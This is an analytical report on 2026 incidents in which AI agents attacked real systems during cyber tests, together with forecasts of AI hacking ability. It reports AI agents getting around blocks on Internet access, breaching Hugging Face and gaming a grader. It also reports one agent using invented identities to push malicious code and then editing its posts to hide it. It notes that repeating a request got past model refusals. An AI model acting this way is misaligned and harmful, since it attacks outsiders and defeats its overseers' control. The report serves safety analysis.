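Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some earlier warnings and failed to act on others. Agents had been leaving one another notes during training since May, and an internal team saw some of this activity late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents overloaded the shared software service, and it failed. OpenAI's repair also erased the message board, and the company restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

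OpenAI was monitoring the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from the incident. The failures in June show that an alert helps only if the person who receives it understands how serious it is.

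### Real targets in AISI's and Anthropic's tests

A few days after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI had its own incident while comparing two cyber ranges. It had run seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live Internet, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no real-world harm but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

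AISI had given the agents Internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not broken out of any containment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. That mistake cannot fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

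Sol's two actions came from a single run, so Sol misbehaved in 1 of its 35 runs, compared with 9 of 43 for Mythos 5 and none of 44 for the other five models. These figures probably exaggerate the difference between the models, because one agent's misbehaviour may have led to misbehaviour in several later runs. That agent had left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This is also a second example of agents cooperating without anyone arranging it, this time through a public website.

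AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. As at OpenAI, the alert came from general security monitoring, and nobody was watching the test as it ran.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic looked for similar behaviour in its own past tests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the Internet and found three incidents involving the test environment of Irregular, the outside tester that later assessed Astra. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the incidents covered six runs and that Anthropic blamed a misconfigured environment. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, according to Anthropic, quoted by Willison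 (2026), and the earliest incident took place in April.

In these runs, the testers had told Claude to complete a capture-the-flag exercise in a simulation with no Internet access. Claude was doing roughly what they had asked, against targets they had wrongly said were not real. The breaches are therefore better evidence that a setup mistake can turn a test into a real attack than that Claude tends to exceed limits.

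Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is only partly reassuring, because it counts only the breaches Anthropic found, and in most of the other runs Claude may never have come across a real system to attack.

| | OpenAI | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | Exploit a particular flaw in a test program | Solve a simulated network | Capture the flag |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Deliberately open | Open by mistake |
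| Did the agents know the targets were real? | Often, judging by their reasoning | Mixed evidence | Their instructions said otherwise |
| Who was affected | Hugging Face and a few other services | Open-source maintainers and other people online | Three organisations |

### An unrequested attack in simulation

Accidents are weak evidence of how often AI agents attack without being told to, because nobody controlled the conditions or counted the times nothing happened. On 28 September AISI reported a more systematic test with simulated targets. The models could carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install, but nobody had requested one and the targets were outside the task. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off.

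Astra completed attacks almost five times as often as Sol. Some of that gap probably comes from skill rather than inclination to attack, since Astra is much better at hacking. For example, if both models had tried to attack in 40% of their runs, they would match AISI's figures if Astra had succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%.

OpenAI's bait test, described earlier, ranked the models in the opposite order, with only Sol attacking. That test used tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI had increased training against the behaviour involved, so Astra may have learned to avoid attacks like that one but not attacks in general. The two tests may also have used different versions of Astra. The two results support OpenAI's caution about generalising from a clean test.

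As with Zero Energy, the result is a poor guide to what ordinary customers would see, but a better guide to what developers and testers would see, because they regularly run models without the filters.

### Whether such agents could keep themselves running

The agents that attacked Hugging Face relied on OpenAI's computers, and their part in the attack ended when their runs ended. To keep operating after that, they would have needed to copy their model to machines OpenAI did not control and keep it running there. AISI has tested models on simplified versions of the steps involved, and the success rate of the best models rose from under 5% to over 60% over two years.

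That is fast progress, but as with the stages of an attack, scores on separate steps overstate the chance of completing them all. Without retries, an agent with a 60% chance at each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. Some steps are also harder than others. In AISI's tests in 2025, models could rent computers from a cloud provider and copy model files out of a weakly protected system. They had trouble passing the identity checks that some providers require and setting up copies that would keep running reliably after somebody tried to remove them.

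The July incident suggests that some of these obstacles are lower than they were. Agents found working credentials, ran programs on other people's machines, and stored their files in an outside account. An agent that steals access to a computer doesn't need to pass an identity check to rent one. But the research model was probably far too large to run on whatever machines the agents broke into, and keeping a server once its owner starts looking for intruders is much harder than taking it over for a weekend.

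### Aims of their own, or poor confinement

These incidents can be read as early signs of AI systems pursuing their own aims. The agents cooperated without being asked, called themselves a "collective", collected credentials they had no clear use for, and continued after recognising that the attack was out of bounds. The incidents can also be read as a result of the test conditions, because testers told capable systems to hack, gave them impossible tasks with the usual filters off, and failed to confine them.

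Most of the evidence on motive favours the second reading. Nearly all the agents that joined the attack were seeking information about the grader, and AISI also concluded that its agents acted to complete their task. The setup also made a large difference. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT uses, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some comparisons.

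But agents did such things even when no one had told them to hack. In early May, before any of this, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that required files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to break through the restrictions on its Internet access. A few days later, another agent needed a missing file of protein data and left the first known note asking other agents for help. Neither task involved security, but in both, as in ExploitGym, the agent could not finish the job by permitted means.

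OpenAI also found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common over one training run, and that the training had reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. The most likely explanation therefore lies between the two readings. Training seems to have produced a strong habit of getting a passing result by whatever route worked, and some agents extended this to helping others get one. Such a habit can cause an attack even if the agents have no goal beyond the task. Better isolation would contain the habit but not remove it.

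Two experiments could distinguish between the explanations. Testers could tell agents partway through that their score was final. If the agents kept collecting credentials, passing the test could not be the reason. Testers could also give full marks for reporting that a task is impossible. If attacks then almost disappeared, that would suggest the pressure of unsolvable tasks had caused them.

Testing agents under an explicit ban on touching outside systems would also be informative, since AISI had not imposed one. The ExploitGym agents were told to use only the intended flaw, and they put great effort into getting around that rule. If agents also broke an explicit ban while working on a task they could solve, poor instructions would be a much less plausible explanation.

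The hardest case to rule out is a model that behaves well because it expects to be watched. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction does not rule this out, because the ChatGPT setup might also make a model expect supervision. Testers would have to compare runs in which the model had good reason to think it was monitored with runs in which it did not. There would be evidence that a model had its own aims if it sought the same thing, such as more computing power or protection from shutdown, across many unrelated tasks, and did so more often when it expected nobody to notice.

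METR had proposed some of these questions before its staff went to OpenAI. The Decoder reports that they included whether agents would have been willing to do something worse, and whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour. The agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions from the investigation. Wijk and his colleagues also could not run new experiments on the research model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use the model either.

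## Projections from measured trends in cyber capability

The incidents of July and the campaigns of the autumn show what AI agents could do in 2026. Researchers usually estimate what later models will do by measuring how fast recent ones have improved and extending the trend. The standard measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR introduced this measure for software engineering, and others have applied it to hacking.

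### How a time horizon is computed

Testers start with a set of hacking tasks and find out how long an expert needs for each. Getting records out of the dental surgeries' appointment program might take 20 minutes, and taking over the head office network might take ten hours. The model attempts every task, and the testers fit a curve to its successes and failures. One common form is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

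*P* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes an expert *t* hours. *H* is the 50% horizon, the value of *t* at which *P* is one half. The number *b* sets how steeply *P* falls as tasks get longer.

If *H* is four hours and *b* is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its horizon is therefore one hour at an 80% success rate and four hours at 50%, so a horizon means little unless the success rate is given.

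Testers estimate a doubling time by plotting the horizon of the best model at each date. If the best model in January had a horizon of 30 minutes and the best one ten months later had a horizon of two hours, the horizon doubled twice, or once every five months.

In its May post on the pace of progress, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. The estimate assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and tasks similar to AISI's own, which are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates of the completion time for the rest.

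The choice of human completion times can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, found that the best models of mid-2025 succeeded half the time at tasks that took experts six minutes. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) found a 50% horizon of about an hour, using a March 2025 hacking contest in which nearly 4,000 human teams solved at least one challenge. That hour was the median competitor's time, and the median competitor is probably slower than a professional. Peters also gave each model only one attempt. Replying to a comment on his study, he agreed that his choice of human times could be a significant reason why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

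Doubling times are less sensitive to this problem. If every human time in a study were twice as long, every model's horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would change only if the errors were proportionally larger for some task lengths than for others.

### The measured doubling times

In a note to his funders, Peters writes that his early work led to the formation of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit. Lyptus's larger study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The table compares the estimates, and its last column shows how many times longer the horizon would become in a year at each rate.

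| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months | 5 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 3 times |
| AISI, February 2026, for models since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 6 times |
| Lyptus, for models since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2 times |
| Lyptus, for models since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4 times |
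| METR's software tasks since late 2024, as calculated by AISI | 80% | 4.2 months | 7 times |

The estimates for models since 2024 agree fairly well, but they are not independent. They cover many of the same models and use the same basic method, so a weakness in the method could affect all of them. The number of models is also small. AISI checked whether its February figure depended on any single model by leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

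Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either AISI trend predicted. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a 16-minute horizon. At one doubling every 4.7 months, reaching eight hours from there would have taken roughly 23 months. Mythos Preview, announced about six months after Sonnet 4.5, solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking at the time, but even starting from a horizon four times as long, reaching eight hours would have taken more than a year at that rate.

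Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion without using how long tasks take humans. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The index includes some of AISI's results, so it is only a partly independent check. It also mostly measures how well models build exploits, because the best models had nearly mastered every benchmark Epoch AI found for discovering flaws in source code.

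In May AISI could not tell whether the two models marked an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. An isolated jump would bring every later projected date forward by the same few months, while a faster trend would bring distant dates forward by much more.

Evidence since then suggests continued fast progress but doesn't give a new doubling time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that, after the Astra models solved Zero Energy, AISI said it had no evidence that the acceleration since April would slow. But AISI doesn't use cyber ranges to calculate time horizons, and a small improvement in a model can raise its range score sharply.

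### A worked extrapolation

Lyptus's figures for GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, show how such a trend becomes a forecast. With two million tokens per task, the model had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours. To find out when a model might reach 40 hours, about one working week for an expert, we need the number of doublings between the two:

months = doubling time × log₂(40 / 3.1) = 5.7 × 3.69 ≈ 21

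This gives November 2027. But Lyptus also estimated the model's horizon with a budget of ten million tokens, and it rose to 10.5 hours. A 40-hour horizon is fewer than two doublings from there, which gives January 2027. The model and doubling time are the same in both calculations, so the larger token budget alone brings the date forward by ten months.

| Assumed doubling time | From 3.1 hours (2 million tokens) | From 10.5 hours (10 million tokens) |
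|---|---|---|
| 9.8 months (Lyptus, since 2019) | February 2029 | September 2027 |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus, since 2024) | November 2027 | January 2027 |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | July 2027 | November 2026 |

The table covers more than two years, and none of its assumptions is absurd. The last row uses AISI's rate for 80% horizons, which is reasonable if the shape of the success curve has stayed about the same.

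A forecast of when AI will be able to do hacking tasks that take a person a week is incomplete unless it gives a token budget. Attackers' budgets vary widely. Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in one intrusion, 140 times the larger of Lyptus's two budgets. Their time horizon was not necessarily 140 times longer, since agents can waste tokens and extra ones may bring less and less benefit. But a test with a small budget may be a better guide to what a low-budget attack can do than to what a determined state can do.

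The 10.5-hour figure may be too high. According to AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, Lyptus obtained it by rerunning the tasks GPT-5.3-Codex had failed, this time with more tokens. The model therefore gets a second attempt at the tasks it failed, while its lucky successes still count. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task would average 75% this way even if the extra tokens did nothing.

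There is also reason to think the forecast dates are too late. AISI finds that recent models benefit more from high token limits than older ones did. If so, horizons have grown faster when measured with a large budget than with a small one, and 5.7 months is too slow a rate for the larger budget.

Projected dates also depend on the starting point. *Import AI 452*, 4o4 AI's summary of a newsletter article on the study, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was above both of Lyptus's trend lines. Extrapolating from a model above the trend line gives an earlier date than extrapolating from the line itself.

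Shorter projections are much more reliable. In its evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used its software trend to help set an upper limit on the abilities OpenAI might reach within six months. Over six months, a doubling time of 5.7 months makes the horizon 2.1 times longer, and one of 9.8 months makes it 1.5 times longer. Over 21 months, the same doubling times make it about 13 times and 4 times longer.

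Spending also makes trends in real discoveries harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations just after Mythos Preview appeared. In April the count was 142% above the 2025 baseline, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing, so some of the increase may have come from more searching rather than a better model.

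### Why the method is failing at the top

Measuring a model's time horizon requires that it fail some of the longer tasks. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time.

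Under this formula, when scores are nearly perfect, small differences in success rate produce large differences in the estimated horizon. If *b* is again 1, a model that solves 95% of 12-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 228 hours, and one that solves 99% has a horizon of 1,188 hours. Six tasks are far too few to detect that four-point difference, because with one attempt at each, the weaker model would still solve all six about three times in four. If *b* were 2, the horizons would be only 52 and 119 hours. Determining which value of *b* is right requires longer tasks on which the models sometimes fail.

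AISI keeps its token limit low so that models fail some tasks and can be compared over time. Without the limit, it says, success rates are too high for it to calculate horizons. But with the limit, a model can fail by running out of tokens on a task it could otherwise solve. As models improve, their scores depend more on how efficiently they use tokens.

Longer tasks would help, but timing ten experts on a 40-hour task takes 400 hours of skilled work and yields one point on the curve. AISI already has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks. AISI also sorts tasks by the experience they need, and models are reaching the top of that scale too. In 2025 they began to complete some tasks at its highest level, which typically need more than ten years' experience, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

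The forecasts are therefore hard to check. One combination in the extrapolation table puts a 40-hour horizon in November 2026. That month has passed, but tasks of up to 12 hours are too short to show whether the forecast came true.

### What a horizon leaves out

A time horizon measures how much expert work an agent can replace on one task, not how long it can stay inside a guarded network. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites figures from the security company Mandiant showing that intruders stayed in victims' networks for a week or less in about 42% of intrusions and for more than six months in 12%. Much of that time is spent waiting. In the Kaspersky case, for example, the agent was active for about six hours over more than two weeks. A 40-hour horizon might therefore cover all the skilled work in a months-long intrusion, but it wouldn't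 show that the agent could remain hidden for months.

AISI says the trend does not show how well these abilities will work against defended, real-world systems. Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evasion in Irregular's tests, so success against monitored networks may be growing more slowly than the horizon.

A 50% or 80% success threshold also suits some attackers better than others. In the invented example with a four-hour horizon, the model would complete a tenth of tasks that take an expert 36 hours. That would be enough for someone like the hacker in the Cairn campaign, who reportedly got into about a tenth of his targets. An intelligence service with one chance at a ministry might want 99% reliability, which the same model would reach only on tasks that take an expert about two and a half minutes. A published horizon may therefore understate the danger to neglected websites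 and overstate the danger to well-guarded targets.

The tests also don't measure coordination, because each involves one agent and one task. A hundred agents with 40-hour time horizons can't necessarily carry out an operation that would take a hundred experts a 40-hour week. Time horizons could not have predicted how the agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up their work.

### When attackers get the capability

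The trends describe the best models, which are mostly closed. Developers of closed models keep the parameters private and can monitor users, block requests or withdraw the model. Developers of open-weight models give up these controls. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how long the best open models took to match closed ones. The gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and had narrowed to 4 to 7 months by mid-2026.

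The recent range of estimates comes mainly from GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. On single-skill tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the cyber range result weaker evidence because it has few such ranges and can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

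Other estimates are close. Lyptus put the lag at 5.7 months, the same as its estimate of the doubling time, so the best open model had about half the horizon of the best closed one. Later in 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index. This doesn't show that the gap had widened again, because AISI and Epoch AI use different tests.

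Adding the lag to a forecast for the best closed models gives an estimate of when attackers could use the same ability without restrictions. If a closed model reached a 40-hour horizon in January 2027 and the lag stayed at 5.7 months, an open model would follow around the end of June. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. An open model of similar ability would follow between January and April 2027 with a lag of 4 to 7 months, or between March and July with the older lag of 6 to 10 months.

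These dates depend on open models keeping pace with the large improvements that began in April, and AISI warns that its results do not predict this. They also depend on the leading open developers continuing to publish their models. A government that feared attacks could block publication, or a company could decide to sell access instead.

The lag also varies with the skill tested. In a joint British and American test in July, another open model, Kimi K3, was better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at building exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap looks smaller on simulated company networks. The testing company Vals found in November that a DeepSeek model completed 73% of its tasks on average, compared with 81% for OpenAI's restricted Daybreak model, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой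 моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. Since attackers need several skills, the first open model to match Astra on one test may still be well behind it in a real intrusion.

Safeguards in open models did little to slow AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. A cyber range attempt of 100 million tokens with this model cost an estimated $1.19 at the developer's prices, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which would make up for part of the lag in capability when the attacker does not need a particular victim. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, and extra attempts do not help if a model cannot do an essential step at all. Running such a model privately also requires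 expensive hardware.

RAND found that publicly available models had already made complex offensive tasks possible for novices who could install Claude Code. For those tasks, these attackers don't have to wait for open models to catch up, so the lag gives defenders no extra time.

For abilities that developers manage to restrict, AISI describes the lag as a short period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. Four to seven months may be plenty for a browser that updates every few weeks. But in RAND's earlier figures, minor updates for industrial control systems come out every 178 days on average, so the whole period might include only one. Nearly seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, most of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known fix.

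## Government assessments and written scenarios compared with events

A time horizon measures what a model can do, but it doesn't show who will use that ability or against whom. Governments forecast that by judgement, using secret intelligence as well as published tests. Some researchers instead write scenarios that describe an imagined future month by month. Enough time has passed to check two British government assessments, from January 2024 and May 2025, and the early part of the well-known scenario *AI 2027*.

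### What "unlikely" means in a British assessment

The NCSC, which wrote both assessments, uses a fixed set of seven terms for probability, called the "probability yardstick". The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) lists them.

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
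| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

"A realistic possibility" here means almost even odds, though many people would use the phrase for a one-in-ten chance. "Unlikely" means roughly a three-in-ten chance, so if the NCSC calls ten events unlikely and judges them well, about three will happen. One such event happening is therefore weak evidence that the NCSC judged badly. If the NCSC had given the event a 30% chance and a rival forecaster had given it 60%, its occurrence would favour the rival by only two to one.

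Forecasts that something will "almost certainly" happen should be wrong no more than one time in twenty, but a vague forecast can easily meet that standard. The NCSC's 2025 judgement that AI would almost certainly "continue to make elements of cyber intrusion operations more effective and efficient" could hardly have been wrong, so its less certain judgements are a better test of its forecasting.

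The yardstick measures only how likely a statement is to be true. British analysts have a separate confidence rating (high, moderate or low) for how sound their evidence is and how easily the judgement might change. Neither NCSC assessment gives these ratings for its forecasts, though the second warns that "technical surprise is likely".

### The assessment of January 2024

In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, the NCSC looked two years ahead. It expected AI to help attackers most with deceiving people, and also with researching victims and sorting stolen data. It expected AI to make existing techniques for finding flaws, building exploits and moving through networks more efficient, but said this work would "continue to rely on human expertise". It judged that any gains in this work would highly likely go only to attackers who were already capable. The assessment's summary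 table, however, lists a moderate improvement for novices in malicious software and exploits, from a low base.

The NCSC's forecast assumed that there would be no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, which it defined to include AGI. It warned that a breakthrough could have "significant implications for malware and zero-day exploit development", but made no direct forecast about AI finding zero-days. Anyone who overlooked the assumption would have found the forecast more reassuring than the NCSC intended.

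Events up to January 2026 fit the assessment fairly well. In July 2025 Ukraine's cyber emergency team described LameHug, a malicious program used by the Russian hacking group APT28. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, LameHug contained plain-language task descriptions and used an open-weight language model to turn them into commands, so a scan of the program would not find the usual malicious code. People had written all the scripts that controlled it. Gianpaolo Russo, an engineer at the American research organisation MITRE, called the operation "fairly primitive".

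The GTG-1002 spying campaign, which Anthropic disclosed four months later, relied much more on AI. If Anthropic is right that the Chinese state sponsored it, the attackers were already capable, as the NCSC had predicted. But Claude did most of the tactical work, so the campaign relied less on human expertise than the assessment had implied.

The 2024 assessment also said that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks. The NCSC's counts of nationally significant incidents give this mixed support. The count rose from 89 in the year to August 2024 to 204 in the following year, but ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that it fell to 80 in the year to August 2026.

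Neither the increase nor the decrease shows how much AI affected the number of attacks. The counts depend on what victims report and how officials classify it, and the last count ended before most of the ARTEX and Cairn campaigns. But a prediction that serious incidents would rise steadily as AI models became more skilled would have been wrong for Britain that year.

### The assessment of May 2025

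The second assessment, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, made more specific forecasts. The table compares five of them with the record to December 2026.

| Forecast to 2027 | NCSC's term | In tests | On real networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes attackers better at exploiting known flaws | Almost certain | Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench | exploit_agent automated this work; the PaperCut attacker probably used AI for it |
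| AI improves skilled attackers' discovery and use of zero-days | Highly likely | Mythos Preview and Astra found many unknown flaws | Google stopped one criminal attack that probably used AI in this way |
| Skilled attackers use AI automation to evade detection and attack more targets | Highly likely | Astra was hardly better than Sol at evasion | Many more targets, but often conspicuous attacks |
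| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | Astra models solved Zero Energy | Agents attacked Hugging Face without orders; no confirmed case that a person ordered |
| Everyone has access to AI for defence | Remote chance | – | Developers restricted their strongest cyber models to selected partners and customers |

The NCSC's zero-day forecast was right about the direction of change but may have been too narrow about who would benefit. The agency wrote that AI would "highly likely enhance zero-day discovery and exploitation techniques to 2027" for skilled attackers who could retrain models or build their own. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian state hackers have retrained open models for their intelligence needs. But Google attributed the May 2026 exploit to a criminal group, and nothing in the public accounts suggests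 that the group had built or retrained a model.

"Enhance" also understated what happened in testing. By the end of 2026, a model had found its own way through a current browser's protections in under two days, while a reader in 2025 might have taken the word to mean that experts would work somewhat faster.

In both assessments, the NCSC warned that defenders had less and less time to install a fix before attackers exploited the flaw. In 2024 it said AI was highly likely to make this problem worse. In 2025 it said the time between disclosure and exploitation had "shrunk to days" and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further.

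A campaign that starts after four days still fits the NCSC's description of 2025, so the PaperCut case doesn't prove this forecast right. Showing that AI has shortened the period would take figures for many flaws, ideally with separate figures for attackers who used AI and those who did not.

### Whether the "unlikely" attack happened

The assessment's most important forecast for this scenario was that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely to 2027, and that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop". "To 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year, and the NCSC does not define "advanced".

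Among attacks that people ordered, none was both fully automated and clearly advanced. The Cairn hacker's agents needed only very short instructions, but their targets were mostly online shops. Vapor Panda attacked foreign ministries and defence firms, but an operator kept giving its agents instructions. On this evidence, skilled people still mattered for difficult targets, but the claim that they would have to stay involved looks too strong for poorly protected ones.

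The agents that broke into Hugging Face used advanced methods without human direction. They exploited previously unknown flaws and moved through the company's systems 14 months after the assessment appeared. This case probably contradicts the forecast if it covers any fully automated attack, although the attack did not bring the agents the intended benefit. If the forecast covers only attacks that hostile groups develop and launch, it had not clearly failed by December 2026.

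The NCSC probably meant the second, because its assessment covers criminals, states and other people who misuse AI, but not AI agents that attack without being asked. This omission matters more than whether "unlikely" was the right word, because readers can't get useful warning of a danger from a forecast that doesn't cover it.

In August 2026 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did address that danger in an NCSC statement on the incidents during AI tests. He called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight, and said that detecting such behaviour afterwards would not be enough. OpenAI's experience supports his point, since Hugging Face had removed the intruders before OpenAI realised that they were its own agents.

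### What scientists reported in February 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, came out after the two NCSC assessments and before the summer's incidents. *Attackers don't need AGI*, a summary by the security conference Black Hat MEA, says the report stated explicitly that AI was not carrying out real-world cyberattacks from start to finish. In the semi-autonomous attacks the report described, AI did operational tasks while people intervened at critical decisions.

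This described the situation when the report appeared, so later events do not make it a failed forecast. It also matched GTG-1002, the best-documented case at the time. But the public record includes only attacks that someone has discovered and disclosed.

The report's explanation was that models lost track of long, multi-stage tasks and struggled to recover from simple errors without human help. That explanation became outdated faster than the report's description. Within ten months, both Astra models had repaired their own tools on AISI's Zero Energy range, and the Cairn agents had spent hours finding a way around a well-protected application. The weakness remained, as the confusion among the Hugging Face attackers showed, but it no longer prevented models from completing long operations.

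The report also gave early evidence that AI was strong at individual tasks. In one major competition, an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software and finished in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. AI still could not complete whole attacks, so either fact alone would have given a misleading picture of what it could do to a company.

In August 2025, Russo made a bolder forecast that attackers would soon give AI more power to reason and make decisions, with people supervising only at a high level. The Cairn campaign came close to this. He also expected each agent to reason for itself, with control spread among the agents so that the attack would not depend on a single line of communication. ARTEX has not matched this second prediction, because its planning agent divides the work and a single controller ran the Vapor Panda campaign.

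### The warning after Zero Energy

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) accompanied AISI's Zero Energy results on 1 December. According to Help Net Security, its author, Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some UK company networks on their own. He based this on the security practices the NCSC commonly finds.

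Haigh's forecast goes beyond the test to real networks, but it is hard to check because "perhaps likely" isn't a term on the yardstick and he did not say what proportion of networks he meant. Even a small proportion could matter. If 5% of networks were open to such an attack and each attempt cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on the range, an attacker would spend about $3,400 on computing per success. The real cost could be much higher, since a failed attempt might run far longer than a successful one.

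He also said that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, and that it provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The forecast is therefore best supported for companies that do not monitor their networks closely, many of which may be less secure than the simulated network.

Haigh also wrote that open models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's would likely become available during 2027. He used AISI's estimate of the lag, so his forecast depends on the same assumptions as the dates projected earlier from that estimate.

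He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. That would include the NCSC's own May 2025 assessment, which is only 19 months old and was meant to last until 2027. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that AISI had also expected its own test range "to hold for a lot longer", Engadget reports. So two expert bodies with unusually good access to the models underestimated how fast the models would improve.

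The NCSC's newer forecasts run to 2028. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that the centre thinks a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware is highly likely to hit British critical infrastructure by then. In June, the centre said that attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

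The ransomware forecast sets no minimum level of autonomy or damage, so very different events could fulfill it. Ransomware that used a language model to write its commands, as LameHug already did, might count even if it hit only one small water company, and so would a blackout carried out entirely by AI agents. A forecast that specified both minimums would give infrastructure owners a better idea of what to prepare for.

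### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, with Scott Alexander and colleagues, is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. It gives dates for developments in hacking and for the theft of model weights, the parameters a thief would need to run a model.

| Date in the scenario | What happens | Record to December 2026 |
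|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain's best model is a good hacker because it has learned to write code and use the web | Broadly right: GTG-1002 used Claude for most of its tactical work |
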